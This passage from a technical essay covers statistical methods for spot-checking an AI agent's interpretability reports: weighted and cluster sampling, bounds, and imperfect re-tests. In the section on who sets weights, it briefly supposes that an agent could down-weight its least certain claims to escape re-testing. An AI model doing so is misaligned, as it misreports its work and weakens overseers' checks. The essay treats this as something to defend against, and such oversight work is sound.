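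Another method randomly turns each partial error into a full error or none. If a claim is overstated by half, the checker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the claim as completely false if the number is 0.5 or less. Pap and van Zuijlen show that this "all or nothing" method has at least its stated confidence at every sample size. But two checkers with identical experimental results can get different bounds (5.0% and 7.9% in the example above).

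Newer work offers guarantees that hold without a large sample. Hendriks (2018), in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables*, derives upper bounds from a running score that is not expected to rise if the average error is at or above the limit. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) gives bounds that hold at every stage of a weighted draw, so sampling can stop early.

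For a spot check of about 60 draws, counting every partial error in full is a sensible default. It needs no new formula, and in the example it raises the bound only from 6.5% to 7.9%. The Stringer bound is worth the extra work if many claims turn out to be slightly overstated.

Neither method should let errors cancel out. If switching off one head has a larger effect than the report claims, that doesn't correct a false claim about another head. Some auditors do subtract understated entries from overstated ones, but when Berger and colleagues tested a version of the Stringer bound that does this, the bound exceeded the true error in as few as 68% of samples.

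### Testing every heavy claim and sampling the rest

Treating all 60 sampling points alike causes a problem when a headline claim is partly wrong. If one headline claim is overstated by half, the Stringer formula counts the error once for each sampling point that landed in the claim. The bound is about 7.8% with two such points and about 9.0% with three, so the result depends on the random start, even though the checker has tested all ten headline claims and knows that exactly 20 of their 400 points are wrong.

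It is better to count the headline and light claims separately. The headline claims contribute 20 points, with no sampling uncertainty. The clean sample of 36 light claims is consistent with at most 21 false ones overall, which weigh 43 points. The total is therefore at most 63 points, or 6.3%.

Auditors commonly check every large entry and sample the rest. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), on checking how member states spend EU money, requires auditors who sample by value to check every item larger than the sampling interval, with a few exceptions. They then calculate a new interval for the smaller items. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) likewise has auditors check every extremely expensive claim and treat those claims separately.

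A checker who starts with this design can choose the number of light claims directly. The table compares the plans, assuming every re-test is clean.

| Plan | Re-tests | Highest weighted error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all 300 claims | 54 | 33%, if the sample includes two headline claims |
| 60 points drawn by weight | 46 | 4.9% |
| All ten headline claims and 32 light ones | 42 | 5.0% |
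| All ten headline claims and 50 light ones | 60 | 3.1% |

For the example report, testing all the headline claims and sampling the rest is therefore the best choice. It is simple to explain and needs 42 re-tests instead of 46. Drawing points is more useful when the weights vary widely, for instance when the lighter claims range from half a point to 15 points, because a simple random sample of those claims could easily miss the heaviest ones.

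### Unequal chances for other reasons

A checker may also want to look harder at claims that seem likely to be wrong. Stratified sampling allows this by dividing the list into parts, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The European Commission lets auditors form strata by value, project type or risk. Their sample must include at least 30 items in total and at least three from each stratum they sample at random.

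Suppose the agent never ran an intervention for 90 of the 290 light claims. The checker re-tests all ten headline claims, 30 of those 90 light claims, and 20 of the other 200. All the headline claims are true, but three of the 30 and one of the 20 are false. Four of the 50 light claims tested are therefore false, or 8%, but this overstates the error rate among all 290 because the checker deliberately tested a larger share of the doubtful ones.

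The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, corrects for this. It divides the weight of each false claim in the sample by the chance that the claim had of being selected, and adds up the results:

estimated false weight = sum of (weight ÷ chance of selection) over the false claims found.

Each unsupported claim had a one-in-three chance of selection, so the three false ones represent nine false claims, which weigh 18.6 points. The other false claim had a one-in-ten chance, so it represents ten, which weigh 20.7 points. The estimated total is 39 points, or a weighted error rate of 3.9%. By count, an estimated 19 of the 290 light claims are false, or 6.6%.

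If a claim is partly wrong, the checker first multiplies its weight by the taint. The same estimator works when the checker draws points. A light claim in the 60-point plan has a 36 in 290 chance of selection, so a false one, if selected, adds 16.67 points, or one interval, to the estimate.

The estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, but the reader also needs an upper bound. Adding the usual textbook margin to the estimate is unreliable when errors are rare. In the worst case simulated by Berger and colleagues, the resulting 95% bound exceeded the true error in only 78% of samples.

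A safer method is to calculate a bound for each stratum and add them. To keep the total risk at 5%, the checker allows 2.5% for each of the two sampled strata. Three false claims in 30 then give an upper bound of 26.5%, and one false claim in 20 gives 24.9%. Together, these bounds allow for about 74 false claims weighing 152 points, so the weighted error rate could be as high as 15%. Two-thirds of this comes from the stratum of 200 claims, of which the checker tested only a tenth. Concentrating on doubtful claims helps find errors, but it leaves fewer re-tests to show that the rest of the report is sound.

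### Where the weights come from

Unlike ledger entries, claims about a network have no dollar value to weight them by. Neither do precincts in an election audit, but auditors can weight those by how far a mistake could shift the result. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) considers drawing precincts in proportion to the largest error each could contain, which depends on how many people could have voted there.

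Three candidates seem plausible for a mechanism report. The claim "No other head takes over when H is off" is a useful test of all three. It matters a great deal to anyone who plans to remove a behaviour by disabling H.

A checker could weight each claim by **the measured causal effect** that the report gives for it, such as the fall in accuracy. These numbers already exist, and a claim with an exaggerated effect would be more likely to be re-tested, as an overstated debt is in an audit. But the claim about H would get almost no weight, because it describes an absence, and the measured effect of the other heads is close to zero. Different experiments also measure effects in different units. And the numbers come from the work being checked, where an agent may have attached a real result to the wrong experiment.

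The checker can measure a claim's importance by **the number of conclusions that rest on it**, counting those that would fail if the claim were false. The claim about H scores high if the report concludes that H is necessary, that the circuit is complete and that disabling H removes the behaviour. Two people can do the count separately, without running any experiments, and compare their answers. However, every conclusion counts the same, so a claim that supports five minor remarks outweighs one that supports only the main finding. The count also depends on how finely the checker divides the conclusions, and long chains of dependent claims make counting harder.

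Claims can be weighted by **the harm that would result if a reader acted on the claim and it were false**. This comes closest to the reason for weighting claims at all. Someone who disables H and wrongly believes that the behaviour has gone could release an unsafe model, so the claim gets a high weight. A reader looking for ideas for the next experiment would lose an afternoon and could give the same claim a low weight. The weights therefore depend on the reader and on judgement, so a report with many kinds of readers has no single weighted error rate.

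The harm an error would cause is the best basis for deciding which claims get the most weight. Counting the conclusions that depend on each claim is a useful check, because it can reveal a dull technical claim that the important ones rely on. The measured effect is best used only to separate claims that are otherwise alike, such as two claims about heads with the same role.

### What happens when readers disagree

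The exact number of points matters fairly little. Suppose all ten headline claims and 36 light ones pass their re-tests. The weighted error rate could then be as high as 4.3%. If a reader gives the headline claims only 20 points each, leaving 800 for the other 290 claims, that upper limit becomes 5.8%. At 80 points each, it becomes 1.4%.

Disagreement about which claims are heavy matters much more. For example, a second reader might swap some of the top ten claims for unsampled claims from the light group.

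| Headline claims replaced | Highest weighted error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 8.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 23% |

The experiments and verdicts are the same in every row. The bound rises because the 21 light claims that could still be false might include the promoted ones, which now weigh 40 points each. Replacing a single headline claim nearly doubles the bound.

The second reader can solve this by re-testing the promoted claims. If there are two and both pass, two hours of work brings the bound back to 4.3%. Anyone who publishes a spot check should list the claims they tested and the weights they used, so that readers with other priorities can add to the work.

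### Who sets the weights, and when

The checker has to fix the weights before drawing the sample. Suppose one headline claim is false and everything else passes. The false claim contributes 40 points and the untested light claims up to 43, so the bound is 8.3%, and the report fails because the tolerable rate is 5%. If the checker then decides that the claim was never very important and cuts its weight to two points, the bound drops to 4.7% and the report passes. The checker may sincerely believe in the new weight, since a claim often looks less central once it has failed. Saving a dated copy of the weights before the draw removes the temptation to change them.

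The report's author shouldn't set the weights either. An agent that gave its least certain claims a low weight would make them less likely to be re-tested, and would reduce their effect on the result if they were. Five false claims are certain to be found if they are in the heavy group, but a sample of 36 would miss all five about half the time if they were in the light group. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent may treat whatever worked best in its experiments as central.

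Companies also record the amounts that auditors use as weights, but a company that records a debt owed to it at a tenth of its value lowers its reported assets by the difference. An agent can cut a claim's weight to a tenth and still state the claim just as boldly.

The agent can still help by listing which claims each conclusion depends on, as long as someone else checks the list and assigns the points. If possible, two people should each choose the ten claims that matter most to the intended reader, before they see any results. The checker can then put every claim that either person chose in the heavy group. If they agree on seven, the group has 13 claims instead of ten, which means three more re-tests.

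## What changes when errors come in groups?

The example report's 300 claims come in 30 groups of ten, and one mistake can make a whole group false. The bounds calculated so far don't account for the groups, which is safe as long as the checker draws claims one at a time. Grouped errors become a problem when a checker draws whole groups to save work, or when a reader uses one report to judge the agent's next report.

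### How one mistake spreads

Suppose an agent labels a feature "Texas" when it responds to any place in the southern United States. Every claim that names the feature then contains the same mistake, including the claims that head H activates it, that it promotes the word "Austin", and that suppressing it affects only questions about Texas.

A bug in a shared script can also cause a group of errors. Some software numbers a network's layers from zero and some from one, so a script that mixes the two conventions switches off an attention head in the wrong layer. The script runs without an error message, and if ten experiments use it, all ten produce plausible numbers for the wrong heads.

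An unsuitable ablation baseline biases a set of claims in the same direction. For example, replacing a head's output with zeros can disrupt later layers, so an agent that always uses zero ablation may conclude that every head it tests is necessary.

A narrow set of prompts can also mislead. If the agent tests ten claims only on sentences that begin "The capital of the state containing", all ten may hold for those sentences but fail when the same question is worded differently.

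These mistakes don't always make every claim in a group false. The head in the wrong layer may have a similar effect to the right one, leaving some claims true. Groups can also overlap, since ten claims may share a script while fifty share a set of prompts. The example report's 30 separate groups are a simplification.

### Why single random draws are safe

Spreading 54 re-tests over 30 groups does not necessarily raise the true bound above 5%. A short proof shows why it is a mistake to infer a higher bound from the claim that the re-tests contain at most 30 independent pieces of evidence.

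For a given number of false claims, grouping them does not change the chance that the sample contains none of them. Each draw is equally likely to pick any claim still on the list, so if every claim drawn so far was true, the chance that the next one is true depends only on how many claims remain and how many of those are false. The hypergeometric formula used earlier multiplies these chances together, so it gives the same result wherever the false claims are on the list. A sample is as likely to miss all 20 false claims when they fill two groups as when they are scattered over 20 groups.

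The list of claims is fixed by the time the checker draws the sample, so it doesn't matter whether the errors arose by chance, for example from a bug that the agent might or might not have introduced. For any list with 15 or more false claims, a sample of 54 contains none of them at most 4.7% of the time. The average over such lists can't exceed 4.7% either, however strongly the errors are correlated.

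The bound depends on drawing claims at random, so the checker doesn't have to assume that errors are independent or know which claims belong together. The same reasoning applies when the sample contains one or more errors. It also applies to the random part of a plan that tests all ten headline claims and draws individual claims at random from the rest.

Researchers who sample soil and rock have argued about the same point, because neighbouring patches of ground tend to be alike. *Design-based versus model-based sampling strategies* separates the variation between different samples of the same ground from the variation between different pieces of ground that the same natural process could have produced. Correlation between neighbours matters for the second but doesn't invalidate a bound based on the first. *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*,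 a later textbook chapter, finds that misconceptions persist because words such as "independence" mean different things in the design-based and model-based approaches.

A sample of single claims is also good at finding group errors. If all ten claims in one group of the example report are false, a sample of 54 includes at least one of them 87% of the time. When two false claims in the sample come from the same group, the checker should suspect a common cause and may want to trace it. The two claims still count as two errors, because the formula uses the number of false claims, and counting them as one would make the bound too low.

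The proof assumes that the verdicts are correct. A re-test that reuses the report's faulty script can repeat the original mistake, and no method of sampling claims protects against that.

### The temptation to draw whole groups

The earlier time estimates allowed an hour for each re-test. Suppose instead that each claim takes half an hour, after four hours of preparation for each group to write a new script, collect prompts and load the right features. Re-testing 60 claims drawn individually would take about 138 hours, because they would fall in about 27 of the 30 groups. Re-testing six whole groups, which also contain 60 claims, would take 54 hours.

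The saving comes at a high price. Let two of the 30 groups be wholly false, which makes 20 false claims and an error rate of 6.7%. Six groups drawn at random miss both of the false ones with probability

(24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29) = 0.63.

A checker who draws 60 claims individually has a probability of about 0.01 of missing all 20 errors. Drawing the claims in groups takes the same number of experiments, but the checker will then pass this report nearly two times in three.

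The checker must count groups instead of claims to calculate a valid bound from six clean groups. If ten of the 30 groups contained errors, six random groups would miss them all 6.5% of the time, and if 11 did, 4.6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the sample therefore rules out 11 bad groups but not ten. Every claim in those ten groups could be false, so the report could contain up to 100 false claims, or 33% of the total. If the checker had sampled 60 claims individually and found no errors, the bound would be 13 false claims, or 4.3%.

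A checker who re-tests whole groups would need to cover 23 of the 30 groups to bring the bound below 5%. That would take 230 re-tests and 207 hours, compared with 54 re-tests and about 131 hours for single claims.

A checker might also draw 54 single claims and then re-test a few neighbours of each while the script is loaded. This is a sensible way to look for more errors, but the simple bound should use only the original 54 claims because the neighbours weren't drawn singly.

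### Measuring how alike the claims in a group are

Most groups will be neither wholly true nor wholly false. The intraclass correlation, r, measures how much the claims in a group tend to share the same fate. If p is the error rate of the whole list, then

r = (chance that two claims from one group are both false − p²) ÷ (p × (1 − p)).

The correlation between errors in the same group, r, equals 1 when every group is wholly true or wholly false, and is close to 0 when errors occur independently of group. With an error rate of 10% and r = 0.3, finding one false claim raises the chance that another claim in its group is false from 10% to 37%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes r as the share of total variation that lies between groups.

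The design effect shows how much precision a sample loses through grouping. It is the variance of the estimated error rate under the actual method of sampling, divided by the variance with the same number of single draws. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965. For m claims from each sampled group,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

and dividing the number of re-tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If r is 0.3 and the checker tests all ten claims in each of six groups, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 60 re-tests then give about as precise an estimate as 16 single draws, and the margin of error is nearly twice as wide as 60 single draws would give.

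*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* describes Kish's average group size as a reasonable substitute for m when groups differ in size. The average can mislead when sizes differ a lot, because most claims are then in large groups. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes Katz and colleagues' version of the design effect for yes-or-no outcomes, which uses an average weighted by group size. If half the groups have two claims and half have 18, the plain average is ten, but the weighted average is 16.4. With r = 0.3 and whole groups drawn, using the weighted average raises the design effect from 3.7 to 5.6.

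The design effect describes a variance, and a checker can't use it to calculate an exact bound when a sample has no errors. The table shows three ways 20 false claims could be arranged in the example report. In each case the checker draws six whole groups. The fourth column gives the chance of finding no errors if the effective sample size is treated as a number of single draws, and the last column gives the exact chance.

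| Where the 20 false claims are | r | Effective sample size | Approximate chance of a clean sample | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wholly false groups | 1 | 6 | 66% | 63% |
| Four groups with five each | 0.40 | 13 | 41% | 39% |
| One wholly false group, and one error in each of ten others | 0.46 | 12 | 45% | 5% |

The approximation works well for the first two arrangements but is wrong by a factor of ten for the third. In that arrangement, one bad group accounts for most of the correlation, while the scattered errors make a clean sample very unlikely.

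A sample with no errors contains no information about r. The usual formula compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and both are zero if every verdict is "true". A checker who takes this to mean that r is zero will treat 60 claims from six groups as 60 independent draws and report a bound of about 5%, when the exact figure is 33%.

### How many claims to take from each group

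Two-stage cluster sampling is a middle option between sampling single claims and sampling whole groups. The checker draws some groups at random and then draws a few claims at random from each.

To find the best number of claims per group, let S be the hours needed to prepare a group and t the hours needed to test a claim. Drawing g groups and m claims from each costs g × (S + m × t) hours. The variance of the estimate is proportional to (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ (g × m), so a fixed precision requires g to be proportional to (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m. The total cost is then proportional to

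(S + m × t) × (1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m.

Multiplied out, this contains two terms that depend on m. One is S(1 − r)/m, which falls as the checker takes more claims from each group and spreads the preparation over them. The other is r × t × m, which rises because additional claims from the same group reveal less and less. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √( (S ÷ t) × (1 − r) ÷ r ).

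With four hours per group, half an hour per claim and r = 0.3, m is the square root of 8 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 4.3, so the checker should take about four claims from each group. The next table applies this to a very long report and shows the work needed to match the precision of 60 single draws.

| Claims per group | Design effect | Groups | Re-tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 | 270 |
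| 2 | 1.3 | 39 | 78 | 195 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 29 | 116 | 174 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 23 | 230 | 207 |

Taking four claims per group requires almost twice as many re-tests as single draws but takes over a third less time. The exact number matters little, since any number from three to six takes at most two hours longer than the best plan.

A wrong guess about r does more harm. If the true r is 0.6, the 116 re-tests give about as much information as 41 single draws, instead of 60, and the best number of re-tests per group would have been about two. If r were 0.1, it would have been eight or nine. The checker should take r from earlier checks of similar reports or, without those, guess high.

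These savings apply to estimating an error rate, and they are much smaller for a bound that must hold however the errors are arranged. If 5% of the groups in a very long report are wholly false and the rest are sound, the checker needs to sample 59 groups to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Testing more than one claim in each group doesn't reduce that number.

In the example report, drawing 24 groups and checking three claims from each keeps the risk below 5%, however 15 or more false claims are arranged. This takes 132 hours, while 54 single draws take about 131. The report has so few groups that single draws cover most of them anyway, so they are the better choice here, even with four hours of preparation per group.

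### Experience with knowledge graphs

People who check large databases of facts have tried these methods on real errors. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan, performed in, Space Jam". Software extracts most of them from text, and some are wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* that a person checking a fact about Michael Jordan must first work out which Michael Jordan it refers to. Identifying the person took their annotators about 45 seconds, and checking the fact took another 25. Each further fact about the same person takes only the 25 seconds.

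The method first draws subjects with probability proportional to how many facts each has, then draws a few facts about each chosen subject. A subject with more facts is more likely to be chosen, but each of its facts is then less likely to be drawn. These two effects cancel, so the plain average of the sampled subjects' accuracy rates is an unbiased estimate of the graph's accuracy.

The largest measured time saving was on MOVIE, a graph of 2.7 million facts about films. Checking 174 facts sampled individually took 3.53 hours. A two-stage sample of 178 facts about 24 subjects took 1.4 hours, 60% less, with almost the same margin of error (about five percentage points). On NELL, a smaller graph about sport, the estimated time fell from 2.3 hours to 1.85. On YAGO, where 99% of the facts are right, it barely changed (0.45 hours to 0.44) because 20 to 30 facts were enough by either method.

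Testing every fact about each chosen subject was much less successful. When Gao and colleagues gave every subject an equal chance of being drawn, the annotators spent five hours on MOVIE without reaching the required margin, and the estimated time for NELL was 8.25 hours. Subjects in these graphs vary greatly in size, so the result depended heavily on whether the sample included a large one. There is no simple formula for the best number of facts to test per subject when sizes are unequal, so they searched for it numerically and found that it was between three and five in every graph they tried.

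A checker of mechanism reports can probably expect a smaller saving than the 60% on MOVIE. The margins of error there imply that r was only about 0.04, so an error in one fact about a film was a weak sign of errors in other facts about it. Errors in claims that rely on the same faulty script would be much more strongly correlated.

Gao and colleagues also used the textbook margin of error, which is unreliable when errors are rare. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, tested it in 1,000 simulated checks of YAGO with single draws. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time.

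They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which runs from about 89% to 100% when all 30 facts in a sample are correct. For two-stage samples, they replace the number of facts with the effective sample size. This adjustment mattered most on a medical graph where they had added artificial errors at rates that varied by subject. Omitting it there increased the number of unreliable intervals by up to 150%. On graphs where errors were unrelated to the subject, adjusted and unadjusted intervals were about equally reliable.

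Comparing checking times can flatter cluster sampling when both methods are assumed to check the same number of links. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) checked software that links terms in medical abstracts to standard vocabularies. They grouped links by the wording of the term and tested up to five per group. After checking 2,749 of the 11,184 links, they estimated an accuracy of 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Experts needed about 13 seconds for a link with the same wording as the one before and 25 seconds for a new one. The work took 797 minutes, which they report is 29% less time than the 1,125 minutes they estimate for the same links in random order.

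This comparison uses equal numbers of links, but the precision differs. By the standard formula, about 134 single draws would have given the same margin at that accuracy, and at 25 seconds each they would have taken less than an hour. Something else in the calculation besides grouping must have widened the margin this much, because with at most five links per group, the design effect should be no more than about five. A claim that a grouped sample saves time should be based on a comparison with the smallest single-claim sample that answers the same question.

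*KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) makes more ambitious use of the links between facts by having people check one fact and letting software infer others from it. For example, if Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, then the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. The program always picks the fact that will settle the most others. Gao and colleagues object that a wrong inference can spread through the graph and bias the estimate by an unknown amount, and that the method gives no confidence interval.

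A checker could re-test one claim in a group of ten from a mechanism report and accept the other nine if it passes. This is sound only if the truth of the tested claim guarantees the truth of the others, and a well-made claim list has already removed such duplicates. A shared script that works for one attention head can still give the wrong answer for another.

### From one report to the agent's next

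A bound from spot-checking one report doesn't cover the agent's next report, because the checker sampled only claims from the first. To learn how far to trust the agent's unchecked reports, the checker has to treat each report as one unit in the sample.

Suppose an agent loads the wrong version of the network in one report out of five, making every claim in that report false, while all claims in its other reports are true. A checker re-tests all 300 claims in one report and finds them all true. That report's error rate is exactly zero, but the next report still has a one-in-five chance of being entirely false. If the checker treated the 300 claims as a random sample of all the agent's work, they would calculate an upper bound of 1% on the agent's long-run error rate, which is actually 20%.

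Reports will usually differ less sharply than this, and the design effect gives a rough measure of how much information one report provides about the agent's work. Let r now be the correlation between claims from the same report, compared with claims from the agent's work as a whole. If r is 0.1, the design effect for 300 claims is 1 + 299 × 0.1, or 30.9, so re-testing all 300 provides about as much information as ten independent draws from the agent's work. Re-testing 3,000 claims from one report would add very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1 ÷ r. Estimating r requires more than one report, because r depends on how much reports differ.

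The same problem affects comparisons between agents. If one agent's report has an error rate of 2% and another's has 8%, the first agent may be more careful, or it may have had an easier network to explain. Re-testing more claims from the same two reports won't show which explanation is right.

Grouping also affects the earlier evidence on how often agents are wrong. Khan and colleagues' small networks supplied only about two components each, so grouping reduces precision only a little there. But their ten components in Llama-3-8B all came from one circuit, so they count as a single example of the agents' work when generalizing to other circuits in ordinary language models.

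A laboratory with a large archive of one agent's reports can instead draw 59 reports at random and re-test one randomly chosen claim from each. If all 59 claims are true, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence that the average error rate across the archive is below 5%, counting every report equally. This holds however strongly the claims within each report are correlated, for the same reason that single draws are safe within one report. If preparing 59 different experiments is too much work, the laboratory can test several claims from each of fewer reports, using the formula for the best number per group.

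A reader who cares about whole reports can count reports instead of individual claims. If the laboratory fully checks 14 reports drawn at random from a large archive and all of them meet the reader's standard, fewer than about 20% of the reports in the archive fall short.

Both results describe the archive, and extending them to future reports requires assuming that the agent will keep working in the same way on similar problems. A new language model, a changed software library or an unfamiliar kind of network could make that assumption false, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor results on the Llama circuit suggest. Reports can also share a cause of error, such as a buggy library that the agent uses for every report it writes in a month. Twenty reports from that month would then reveal little about reports written with the next version of the library, so a laboratory that wants to judge the agent should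 draw reports from different months, software versions and networks.

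## What if the re-test gives the wrong answer?

Every bound so far assumes that a re-test flags every false claim and passes every true one. Real re-tests sometimes pass false claims and flag true ones, and sampling more claims doesn't correct these errors.

The PCAOB standard on audit sampling divides an auditor's uncertainty in the same way, into sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk comes from examining only part of the ledger, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, such as choosing a procedure that can't reveal the error or failing to recognise an error in a document. An auditor who examines every entry has no sampling risk but can still miss a material misstatement.

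Suppose a re-test catches 70% of false claims, and a checker runs it on all 300 claims in the example report, of which 15 are false. On average, the checker will flag ten or eleven claims and estimate the error rate at about 3.5% instead of 5%. The re-test will miss the other four or five false claims, even though testing every claim eliminates sampling error.

The PCAOB's view that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible is too optimistic for mechanism reports. A checker has to run an experiment whose result depends on the prompts, the intervention and the measure of success, whereas an auditor can often compare an invoice with a delivery note.

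### Missed errors

The sensitivity of a re-test, s, is the chance that it flags a claim that is in fact false. If a share p of the claims on a very long list is false, each draw produces a correct flag with probability s × p. Ignoring false alarms for now, the number of clean re-tests needed at a 5% risk becomes

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s × p).

With a tolerable error rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 70%, n rises from 59 to 85. For the example report, it rises from 54 to 77.

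| Sensitivity | Clean re-tests needed to bound the rate at 5% | Upper bound after 59 clean re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 5.0% |
| 90% | 66 | 5.5% |
| 70% | 85 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 119 | 9.9% |
| 30% | 199 | 16.5% |

The extra re-tests help only a checker who knows the sensitivity. Someone who wrongly believes the re-test is perfect will stop at 59 and report a bound of 5%, whichever row of the table applies.

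The formula also assumes that the re-test misses each false claim independently. If the experiment can't detect a certain kind of error, running it on more claims won't reveal errors of that kind.

### False alarms

The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that a re-test flags a true claim. If f is 5%, 60 re-tests of a flawless report produce three flags on average. The chance of no flags is less than 5%, so a plan that allows no flags will reject almost every flawless report. The results look just like those from a perfect re-test of a report in which 5% of the claims are false.

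A checker can run a second, independent re-test on each flagged claim and count it as false only if it fails both times. This cuts the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.25%, but it also cuts sensitivity from 70% to 49%, because the second re-test clears some claims that the first correctly flagged. The checker then needs to sample 121 claims from a very long report instead of 85. A flawless report passes this check about 74% of the time.

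Moving the threshold for a verdict also makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical example for people who are out of practice at checking because software usually does it for them. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raises the share of errors they detect from 21.5% to 50.6%. On a flawless report, the same change would raise the average number of false alarms in 60 re-tests from 3 to 12.

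### Correcting the share of flagged claims

A checker who knows both rates can correct for them. Flags come from false claims that the re-test catches and true claims that it wrongly flags, so the expected share of flagged claims, q, is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

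Suppose a re-test with a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags six of 60 claims. The estimated error rate is (10% − 5%) ÷ 65%, or 7.7%. The upper bound on the flagged share is 18.8%, and putting that into the same formula gives an upper bound of 21% on the error rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes s is greater than f, since otherwise the test does no better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when s is only slightly greater than f, the correction becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply, because the formula divides by s − f. The table compares a fairly good re-test with a poor one.

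| Flags in 60 re-tests | Estimate if s = 70% and f = 5% | Estimate if s = 30% and f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21% | −17% |
| 12 | 23% | 0% |
| 13 | 26% | 17% |
| 14 | 28% | 33% |

With the poor re-test, one extra flag moves the estimate by 17 percentage points. A negative estimate means only that there were fewer flags than false alarms alone would produce on average, and the checker should report it as zero.

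The two rates are estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On a test set with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study recalculated the correction 10,000 times with randomly varied rates and resampled papers, so that the final interval would include this uncertainty. It also assumed that rates measured on AI-written reviews hold for pairs of human-written ones, which it describes as plausible but untested. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for choosing how many test items should have each known answer to make the interval as short as possible.

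When a re-test finds no errors, we can't correct that result unless we know how often the re-test catches real errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of customer transactions that flagged nothing in one batch, and argues that this 0% gives no bound on the true error rate without independent human data. A judge that never flags anything would give the same result. If human data showed that the judge catches at least a fifth of errors, 59 clean verdicts would give an upper bound of about 25% on the true error rate.

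### Why the same claim can pass once and fail the next time

Some of the noise comes from using a limited number of prompts. Under the verdict rule for head H, the claim counted as true if accuracy fell below 20% on 200 fresh questions. If accuracy without H is really 18%, the claim is true, but a test with 200 questions will give a result of 20% or more about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 questions, this happens about 1% of the time. Extra prompts usually take only computing time, so this is the easiest mistake to prevent.

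The choice of method can matter much more. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched the small model GPT-2 for the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings tried, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that matter most. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common in the late ones.

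Mahale then fixed one setting at a time. Fixing the metric, which measures how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour, reduced disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing the type of ablation reduced it only to 70%. Fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference. So if an agent repeats its experiment with five seeds and gets similar answers, it has tested one of the least important choices.

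These figures probably overstate the disagreement to expect in a spot check. Mahale compared open-ended searches, while a re-test examines one named component under a fixed rule. Much of the disagreement was also about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, disagreement fell to 27%, versus 38% for random circuits. The study covers one model and one task, and 52% of the usable circuits came from a single metric.

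Rewording the prompts can change the circuit itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied how GPT-2 matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. If a claim about one template fails on another, the re-test may have revealed a real limit on the claim's scope. Whether the flag is correct depends on whether the report claimed the circuit works for all wordings.

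*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), however, found that circuits changed less after paraphrasing the prompts than after resampling the data. It also found more variation in Llama-3.2 models than in the smaller GPT-2, so checks on small models may overstate how reliable re-tests are on larger ones.

Wu and colleagues attribute a third kind of variation mostly to the scoring formula. The usual score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so it can become extreme on prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour. A checker can avoid some false alarms by excluding prompts where the full model's effect is below a chosen minimum.

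Researchers can also make their searches more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a search on random subsets of the data and keeps only the components that are selected often enough. Across 40 seeds and 100 image categories, the circuits overlapped by 97% on average. But a search with a consistent bias can be just as stable, so the overlap doesn't show that the circuits are correct.

### Components that hide each other's effects

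Switching off a head can have little effect because other heads compensate. GPT-2 has three main heads that supply the name in the Mary-and-John task, and researchers have identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads by the effect of switching off each one alone. A backup outranked a randomly chosen head from outside both groups only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much each one's effect grew after the main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%.

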